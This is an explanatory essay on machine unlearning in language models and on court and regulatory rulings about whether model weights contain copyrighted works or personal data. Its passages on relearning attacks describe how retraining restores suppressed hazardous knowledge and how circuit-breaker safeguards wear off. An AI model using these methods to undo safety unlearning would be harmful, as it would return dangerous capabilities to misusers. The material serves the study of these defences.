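The model uses the same weights to predict the unwanted text and other text, so developers usually add ordinary training on data they want to keep. The combined method, called gradient difference, minimizes −(loss on unwanted text) + α × (loss on other text), where α sets the balance. The loss on unwanted text has no upper limit, so gradient ascent can keep raising it until the model is ruined. Later methods, such as negative preference optimization, use a bounded objective to avoid this.

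Making a text improbable is different from removing information about it. Suppose gradient ascent moved the number planted in the canary experiment from first place to last among the candidates. The model would almost never output the number, but anyone who sorted the candidates by probability could find it at the bottom of the list. A model that had never seen the number would rank it at random.

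Another method disrupts the model's internal representations. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, which trains the model to minimize

‖h(unwanted text) − r‖² + α‖h(other text) − h₀(other text)‖²

Here h denotes the activations at a chosen layer, h₀ the original model's activations at that layer, and r a vector pointing in a random direction. The method makes unwanted text produce meaningless activations at that layer, while other text produces much the same activations as before. Weights in later layers don't affect these activations, so the method leaves those weights, and any information they hold, unchanged.

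Researchers commonly judge unlearning methods by whether the model still gives the unwanted answers. The WMDP benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber security, and a lower score counts as success. TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, compares the model with one retrained without some of them, but Yoon and colleagues found that several later studies using TOFU omitted that comparison. MUSE also includes a retrained model, but in its tests of memorized wording and knowledge, less overlap with the original text counts as better. RWKU, which covers real people and facts, has no retrained model.

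### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, count a fact as removed if the weights after unlearning would be the same, apart from random variation, had the fact been different. For example, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, and the training data had said so, successful unlearning would still produce the same weights. In symbols, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is their mutual information, the number of bits you learn about one from knowing the other.

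Nobody can calculate whether unlearning has removed information from a large model's weights, so Deeb and Roger tested whether they could recover the facts. They collected facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied an unlearning method to all of them. They then fine-tuned the model on 628 questions with answers, covering four-fifths of the facts, and tested it on the other 157 questions.

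The other 157 answers can't be inferred from the 628 used for retraining. Deeb and Roger checked this with randomly generated birthdays. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. So if the model begins to answer the other 157 questions after retraining, the information must already have been in the weights, and the retraining only undid whatever was blocking it.

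Researchers tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. No method removed facts the model had learned in its original training. After retraining, the unlearned models scored at least 88% as well as the original model did after the same retraining. Lucky guesses inflate that ratio somewhat. If the original scored 60%, for example, the unlearned model would score about 53%, which is still four-fifths of the original's margin over the 25% expected by chance. Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem. In one test, RMU lowered accuracy on unrelated questions to 25%, and retraining still brought back many of the years the model had been trained to forget.

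The results were different for the birthdays, which the model had learned by fine-tuning. RMU again left most of them recoverable, but the ratio was below 35% for the other two methods. Since guessing alone gives a ratio of at least 25%, those methods may have removed nearly all the information. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Benchmarks such as TOFU, which test unlearning on facts learned by fine-tuning, may therefore overstate how thoroughly it removes facts learned in the original training.

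To check that their test could detect hidden facts, the researchers hid some deliberately. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy fell to 35%, though the layers that had learned the birthdays had not changed. Retraining on some of the birthdays raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

Failure to recover a fact is weaker evidence. A method might hide each fact in a different way, so uncovering some of them could leave the rest hidden.

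### Which data bring the information back

Later studies confirm that retraining often restores suppressed information, but the result depends on the data used. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) used one form of gradient ascent to lower a 6-billion-weight model's accuracy on a set of texts from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%. Training once on the same texts raised it to about 77%. This is weaker evidence than Deeb and Roger's, because the retraining used the texts that the model was supposed to have forgotten. Xu and colleagues also found one case of targeted forgetting that seemed irreversible, so unlearning may not always fail.

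Retraining can restore forgotten content even when the training data doesn't include the forgotten text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that harmless data can have this effect, and attributes it to similar syntax. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), training on a few forgotten samples about either biology or cyber security also restored knowledge of the other subject, while irrelevant samples restored nothing. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) likewise found that a suppressed secret stayed suppressed during training on background text, but came back within one to three steps of training on the secret itself. Cooper notes more generally that further training can bring out text that a model memorized earlier.

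A model can also appear to resist retraining because unlearning has broken it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) therefore measures general damage alongside recovery. In its tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the model unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on questions it was meant to forget after modest retraining.

### Two models with the same outputs

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes between suppressed output, weakened internal representations and "true forgetting", in which the model behaves like one trained from scratch without the data. But matching behaviour doesn't show that the information is gone. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs until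 the two were almost indistinguishable on text in both languages. When they next trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

The speed of relearning is good evidence here because the English-only model shows how fast a network learns Korean with no earlier exposure. The imitator's weights still held something useful for Korean that did not show in its outputs. A new network with random starting weights, trained to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

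This suggests a remedy. A developer can suppress the unwanted information with an ordinary unlearning method, then train a fresh network to imitate the result, a process known as distillation. To save computation, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights instead of discarding them:

new starting weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random noise

Here α sets how much of the old network to replace, and β sets the strength of the noise. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data did, while using 60–80% of the computation. That result comes from small models and simple tasks. The new network also learns from a teacher that was trained on the unwanted data, so it may still depend on that data, much as the student models described earlier picked up a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

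### Keeping the data out from the start

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered the data before training so that their models would lack knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They measured this knowledge with harmless questions on related biology. Their stricter filter discarded every document with two or more terms from a blocklist. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a classifier in the final stage to restore harmless documents. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, both with and without filtering.

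The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Earlier safeguards added after training typically failed within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, disrupts activations much as RMU does. It quickly wore off even under further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which had no effect on the filtered models. An attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject rather than just undo a safeguard that suppresses it.

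Filtering can't stop a model from using information a user gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking did prevent this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination they tested withstood retraining and a supplied passage together. A stronger model might also infer some missing facts from the documents that remain, as the models in the City 50337 experiment did. Filtering also can't help a person who asks for deletion after training, unless the developer trains a new model.

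### When suppression is enough

If the complaint is that a service shows people pictures of Spiderman, an output filter addresses it more directly than retraining, because a retrained model may still be able to draw him. Bogen and colleagues accept that suppression may be enough for some purposes, depending on what the law or policy requires. They add that the filter must itself hold information about Spiderman to recognize him, so the system as a whole still contains some. Deeb and Roger also concede that safety may only require making dangerous information hard enough to reach, but they warn that people tend to overestimate how hard it is.

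This case depends on the company controlling the model. A company that keeps its weights private can filter prompts and answers, watch for misuse and decide who may train the model further. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can run them without the filter or retrain them, and O'Brien and colleagues stress that nobody can recall all the copies. Suppression is therefore a poor substitute for removal when the weights are public. It also protects less if someone steals private weights or if the company lets customers fine-tune the model.

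### What a developer may claim

The weights alone can't prove that a developer has deleted anything. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that different data can produce practically the same weights. A training step uses only the average gradient over a small batch of examples, so a dishonest developer can look for other examples whose average gradient is nearly the same. The developer can then present a false training record that omits the unwanted data, without changing the model. The paper concludes that a developer can only claim to have followed a certain procedure, and that an auditor has to inspect that procedure.

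Evidence based on a model's answers can also mislead. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested eleven unlearning methods on four criteria: forgetting the data, keeping other abilities, not revealing to outsiders what was forgotten, and giving the developer a measurable sign that the requested data had been treated differently. None of the methods met all four. Their own addition improves the average score on each criterion by drafting every answer with the original model and rejecting drafts that reveal the forgotten data. Because the original weights stay in use, this is evidence of suppression, not deletion.

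| What the developer did | What it may truthfully claim |
|---|---|
| Retrained from scratch without listed documents | "We did not train this model on these documents." It can't promise that the model lacks their wording or facts, which other documents may supply. |
| Retrained the affected shards, or replayed training from a clean copy | The same, if its records show that no other part of the model learned from the documents. |
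| Filtered the data before training | "We removed the documents our filter caught." It should say how many the filter is likely to have missed. |
| Distilled a suppressed model into new weights | "We did not train these weights directly on the documents, but their teacher was trained on them." It may add how fast the model relearns, compared with one that never saw the data. |
| Used gradient ascent, RMU or a similar method | "The model no longer gives this information in these tests." It should report how much returned after retraining on related facts, and should not say "deleted". |
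| Added a refusal instruction or an output filter | "Our service blocks this information." The weights are unchanged. |

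## How courts and regulators have decided whether a model holds a copy

In November 2025, two European courts ruled on whether a model's weights can be a copy of its training data. On 4 November, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was not an infringing copy of photographs from the agency Getty Images. On 11 November, the Munich Regional Court held that two OpenAI models contained copies of nine German song lyrics. Much of the apparent conflict between the rulings comes from what each claimant set out to prove.

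### Nine song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and composers, tested GPT-4 and customized versions of GPT-4o. The legal scholar Andres Guadamuz describes the tests on his blog, TechnoLlama. GEMA's lawyers turned off web search so the models couldn't look up the lyrics, instructed the customized versions to act as experts who knew all lyrics, and then asked questions such as "What is the chorus?" The outputs included 25 consecutive words of "36 Grad" and just over 70 words of "Über den Wolken", but as few as 15 words of some other songs, along with invented text.

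OpenAI argued that its models store no specific training data and only reflect patterns learned from all of it. The court saw no need to decide whether this was right. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), which quotes the judgment in translation, the court based its decision on the fact that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained in the model", however memorization works in detail. The court added that a copy can exist even if the model represents the work as probabilities and people need technical aids to perceive it. A claimant can therefore meet this test by showing that the work can be recovered from the model, without showing that it is stored in a particular place in the weights.

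The court compared the lyrics with the outputs and inferred memorization because it considered the songs too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. That inference is strong for the 70 words of "Über den Wolken", because GEMA's prompts supplied little more than the title. It is weaker for a 15-word passage, since models sometimes complete short passages they have never seen. Prompting the models in the same way for songs released after their training would have shown how often that happens. The court also found that the models had taken in the lyrics "in their entirety", but a match of 15 or 25 words is far too short to show that.

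The court accepted part of OpenAI's case. EU law has an exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them, unless the owner has opted out. The court held that language models fall within this exception in principle, and that learning grammar, common terms and semantic relationships from lyrics is analysis. But it held that memorizing the lyrics goes beyond analysis, so the exception doesn't cover it.

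*Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics both in its outputs and in the model, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. When Guadamuz later asked ChatGPT for the words of "Über den Wolken", it refused on copyright grounds. A refusal may satisfy the part of the order about outputs, but the weights may still hold the lyrics. The part about the model is much harder to obey because most unlearning methods suppress information without removing it.

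### Getty's photographs in London

Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion outside the United Kingdom, so Getty argued that the model was itself an "infringing copy" that the company had imported. British law counts storing a work electronically in any medium as copying, and the judge accepted that the medium could be intangible, such as cloud storage. But she held that an article can't be an infringing copy if it has never contained a copy. She relied on an earlier case about a memory chip, which had been an infringing copy only while it held the data.

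The judge accepted expert evidence that such models learn statistical patterns and do not store their training images. The experts compared about 220 terabytes of training images with 3.44 gigabytes of weights, a ratio of roughly 64,000 to 1. At that ratio the weights can't hold every image, but they could still hold some.

She also accepted that memorization can occur, for example with watermarks that appear on many training images. But Getty had not claimed that the model had memorized any of its photographs, and offered no evidence that any output derived from one. Its evidence concerned its watermark, which Getty got the model to draw, according to Haviv and colleagues, by copying the exact grammar and structure of real Getty captions.

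On that evidence, the judge had good reason to conclude that the weights had never contained a copy of a Getty photograph. But the general claim that Stable Diffusion doesn't store training images is too broad, because researchers had already recovered near-copies of some heavily duplicated images from it in 2023.

### Where the two courts really disagree

Taylor Wessing concludes that the two courts' approaches are comparable and that the difference lies in the proof. If Getty had typed in a short caption and received a near-exact copy of one of its photographs, the judge would have had to decide whether weights that can regenerate a picture "contain" it. The Munich court would have had no outputs to compare with the lyrics if GEMA had offered only a watermark.

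Part of the difference between the Munich and London rulings is legal. The Munich court considered it irrelevant whether a model stores a text or reflects patterns learned from it, as long as the model can output the text. The London judge treated the same distinction as a reason for her decision. The laws they applied also differ. EU law covers reproduction "by any means and in any form", while Getty had to show that an imported article was an infringing copy. A British court could therefore still reject a claim based on evidence like GEMA's, though the *Getty* judgment doesn't require it to.

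Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty asked the Court of Appeal in November 2026 to overturn the ruling. Since Getty did not prove memorization at trial, its best chance is to persuade the appeal judges that a model can be an infringing copy without containing a copy of any work. If they agreed, Getty could win without showing that the weights contain any photographs. The ruling would be about how Stability AI made the model, so it would not be evidence about what the weights contain.

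### Six melodies in a music generator

The Munich court developed its reasoning further on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose model turns short text prompts into songs. Conventus Law, a legal news site, reports that the case concerned six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Suno had trained on recordings of all six, which it had taken from YouTube by bypassing a download restriction.

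GEMA gave the model each song's lyrics and title, plus a style tag, but nothing about the melody, harmony or rhythm. The court reasoned that lyrics constrain a tune very little. A stressed syllable has to fall on a stressed beat, but a composer can set the same words to completely different music. If the model produced the original melody, then, the melody must have come from the model. This is a sound way to separate what the prompt supplied from what the weights supplied.

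The number of attempts is a more serious problem, because GEMA entered identical prompts between 4 and 176 times. Suno said that GEMA had provoked the matches, and the court answered that repeating a prompt doesn't steer the model, because the probabilities stay the same. That is correct, but more attempts also mean more chances of an accidental match. If an unrelated tune had a 1% chance of passing as the original, the chance of at least one match in 176 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁷⁶, or about 83%. The chance for a whole melody is presumably far below 1%. The court compared the music note by note and refused to appoint an expert. Repeating the test with songs written after the model's training would have measured this chance directly.

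Suno also argued that its weights could not hold even 1% of the training data. The court replied that GEMA's claim covered only six works, and that research links memorization to how often a work appears in the training data. Estimates of model capacity support this reply.

The court defined memorization more broadly than in the OpenAI case, where it had required the model to have taken over a work completely. Now part of the content is enough, and the copy does not have to be exact. Both sides agreed that the finished model does not contain the recordings, because the software discards fine detail when it converts sound into tokens. The court still held that the model contains the compositions, much as an MP3 file keeps only what people can hear.

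Suno argued that a copy must have a stable, addressable place in storage, which comes close to requiring that it be stored in one place. The court found that condition met for anyone with full access to the weights. It compared the model to a progressively stored JPEG, in which the information about a picture is scattered through the file. The comparison leaves out superposition, because all the data in a JPEG belong to one picture. That difference would matter to someone who had to delete a song, but not if the only test is whether the song can be recovered.

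The court added that if current technology can't prevent memorization, the exception for text and data mining doesn't cover training on protected works at all. Guadamuz had objected to a similar statement in the OpenAI judgment because models can memorize works but don't always do so. Tests of released models support him, since they extracted very little text from most of the books they covered. Developers can limit memorization in advance with differential privacy, but VaultGemma shows that this makes a model much less capable. A higher court may have to decide whether a method that weakens models this much counts as available technology.

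Neither Munich judgment is final. OpenAI's appeal was still pending on the day of the Suno ruling, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report in the music magazine laut.de. Suno can appeal too.

### The opinion in *Like Company v Google*

The Munich court declined to refer the OpenAI case to the EU's highest court, but noted that a Hungarian case already there would clarify the law. In that case, the publisher Like Company is suing Google over the use of its news articles by the chatbot Gemini. Maciej Szpunar, one of the advocates general who advise the judges, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026.

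The Advocate General advised the Court of Justice of the European Union not to answer the two questions about training. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he found no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. He also concluded that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, and the right that Like Company invokes covers only such uses.

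In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) discussed training anyway, to assist the court. He treated it as involving acts of reproduction, and considered the finished model separately from the copying before and during training. He warned that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that Szpunar regards training as generally lawful under the exception for text and data mining, provided that the developer doesn't use obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. That view would not by itself settle whether the exception covers a work the weights have memorized.

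The opinion doesn't bind the court, but the judges often follow such advice. If they do, they will leave the status of weights undecided, and the German appeal courts will have to resolve it themselves or refer new questions.

The case is also a poor test of what weights contain, because Gemini can retrieve articles from the web while it answers. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the publisher's only example, a summary of an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The summary gave the dimensions of a pool that the article never mentioned. Even an accurate summary would not have shown that the article was in the weights, since Gemini could have fetched it. GEMA had ruled out that explanation by turning off web search.

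### A functional test in American law

The United States Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive, reproduce or communicate it, directly or with the help of a machine. Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright, but write that no American court has yet decided whether a model is a copy. Judges have rejected the broader claim that a model is automatically a derivative work, or adaptation, of everything it was trained on.

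In *Kadrey v. Meta* (June 2025), the judge considered recitation only as a possible source of harm to book sales. The plaintiffs' expert could not get any of Meta's models to produce more than fifty words and punctuation marks from their books, and the judge found that nobody could use Llama to read them. Cooper and colleagues showed that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the plaintiffs. This is compatible with the judge's finding because they prompted the model with text from the book.

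Like Cooper and Grimmelmann, the U.S. Copyright Office inferred in its 2025 report that a model's weights hold a training example in some form if the model outputs a near-exact copy of it. The Office sees a strong argument that copying those weights also copies the work. The argument fails if the model has not retained a substantial amount of protected expression. The Office advises Congress and the public, but its view doesn't bind the courts.

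Lemley and Cooper predict a narrower rule. They expect American courts to take a functional approach and find a copy in a model only if it is "straightforward to extract that work in outputs". They consider this the likeliest result under current law but an unsatisfying one as policy, and suggest changes to the law. (Lemley has represented Meta, Stability AI and Anthropic in copyright cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026.)

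Under such a rule, Llama 3.1 70B would very probably contain a copy of the first Harry Potter book, since a few words were enough to get the model to start reproducing it. *The Da Vinci Code* would be harder to decide, because most of the passages the model has memorized from it are too improbable to sample. The Copyright Office's reasoning is also based on what a model can generate, so it leaves the status of such passages unclear too.

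The result of a functional test also depends on who tries to extract the data. If courts consider only what ordinary users can obtain, the same weights could count as a copy when published but not when run behind a filter. They could also become a copy, without changing, if researchers invented a better extraction method. That may be acceptable in a rule about legal responsibility, but it makes such a ruling a poor guide to what the weights encode.

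### The case for separating memorization from copyright

Haviv and colleagues argue that memorization is neither sufficient nor necessary for copyright infringement. It isn't sufficient because copyright protects original expression, not facts, ideas or works in the public domain. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's recitation of *Frankenstein* was extraction, but the novel's copyright expired long ago. Memorization isn't necessary because a model may draw a protected character in a scene that appears nowhere in its training data, such as Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford.

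The amount of protection also varies. A news article that mainly reports facts has "thin" protection, which covers only near-identical copying. A novel with well-developed characters has "thick" protection, so even a reworded version can infringe. A test that counts matching tokens may therefore find too much copying of the article and too little of the novel. Results such as Feldman's theorem are even less useful to a court, because they don't show whether the information a model retains is expression.

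Haviv and colleagues also stress the role of the user who writes the prompt. They cite an American ruling that a company isn't directly liable merely because it owns a machine that others use to make illegal copies. They think courts and researchers should assess the risk that outputs infringe, and stop treating successful extraction as proof that the model contains a copy.

The Munich court partly accepts the point about users. It holds OpenAI responsible for the output of open-ended prompts, which it distinguishes from prompts that steer the model towards a particular result. Guadamuz, who also wants the law to focus on outputs, agrees that reproduction took place in this case, although he dislikes the court's talk of storage.

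The argument for separating the two questions is convincing about legal liability, but it doesn't show that the weights lack the text. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* objects to the Munich ruling on the grounds that nobody can open a file of weights and read a song in it. That doesn't show the text is absent either, since the same is true of an MP3. A rule about outputs also doesn't settle whether a company that publishes its weights has distributed copies. People who download the file may be acquiring memorized books before anyone has generated any text.

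### Whether weights are personal data

The EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, whatever its wording. A model that can give a woman's date of birth in answer to varied questions may therefore hold personal data about her, even if nobody can extract from it any document that mentions her.

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority published a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, arguing that language models store no personal data. It reasoned that a model holds only fragments of words and abstract relationships among them, none of which relates to a particular person. It added that a name in an output may appear by coincidence, and that extracting training data usually takes disproportionate effort. On this view, people's rights to access and correct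 their data cover a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not the model itself.

The argument about fragments fails because fragments can hold personal data if someone can recover the combination. A telephone directory is full of personal data, even though no single digit in it relates to a particular person. Researchers had already extracted a person's name, address and telephone number from GPT-2 in 2020, and coincidence is a very poor explanation for a match of that length. The argument about effort is better, but it depends on the model and the item, so it can't support a conclusion about language models in general.

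The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024. It held that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that authorities must assess each case individually. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from it or obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

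The Board includes probabilistic extraction, which matters for items that never appear in ordinary use, such as the planted number in the canary experiment. It also expects authorities to look at how well a model resists known attacks, including membership inference, which can reveal something about a person without recovering any text. If a model was trained only on one clinic's patient records, for example, learning that a man's record was in the training data reveals that he was a patient there. Dependence can therefore be a privacy problem where it would be irrelevant to copyright.

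Later developments have kept the focus on what someone can recover. In July 2025 the French authority, CNIL, published guidance on how developers can assess whether the GDPR applies to a model, including by testing it with attacks. That September, in a case about coded survey comments, not AI, the EU's highest court held that the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on whether the holder has reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar rule to the GDPR.

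If authorities apply that reasoning to weights, the answer may depend on who has the weights and what other information they have. A developer that keeps its training data can search it for names and test the model on each one. Someone who downloads only the weights has to guess which names to try, though this is easy for well-known people.
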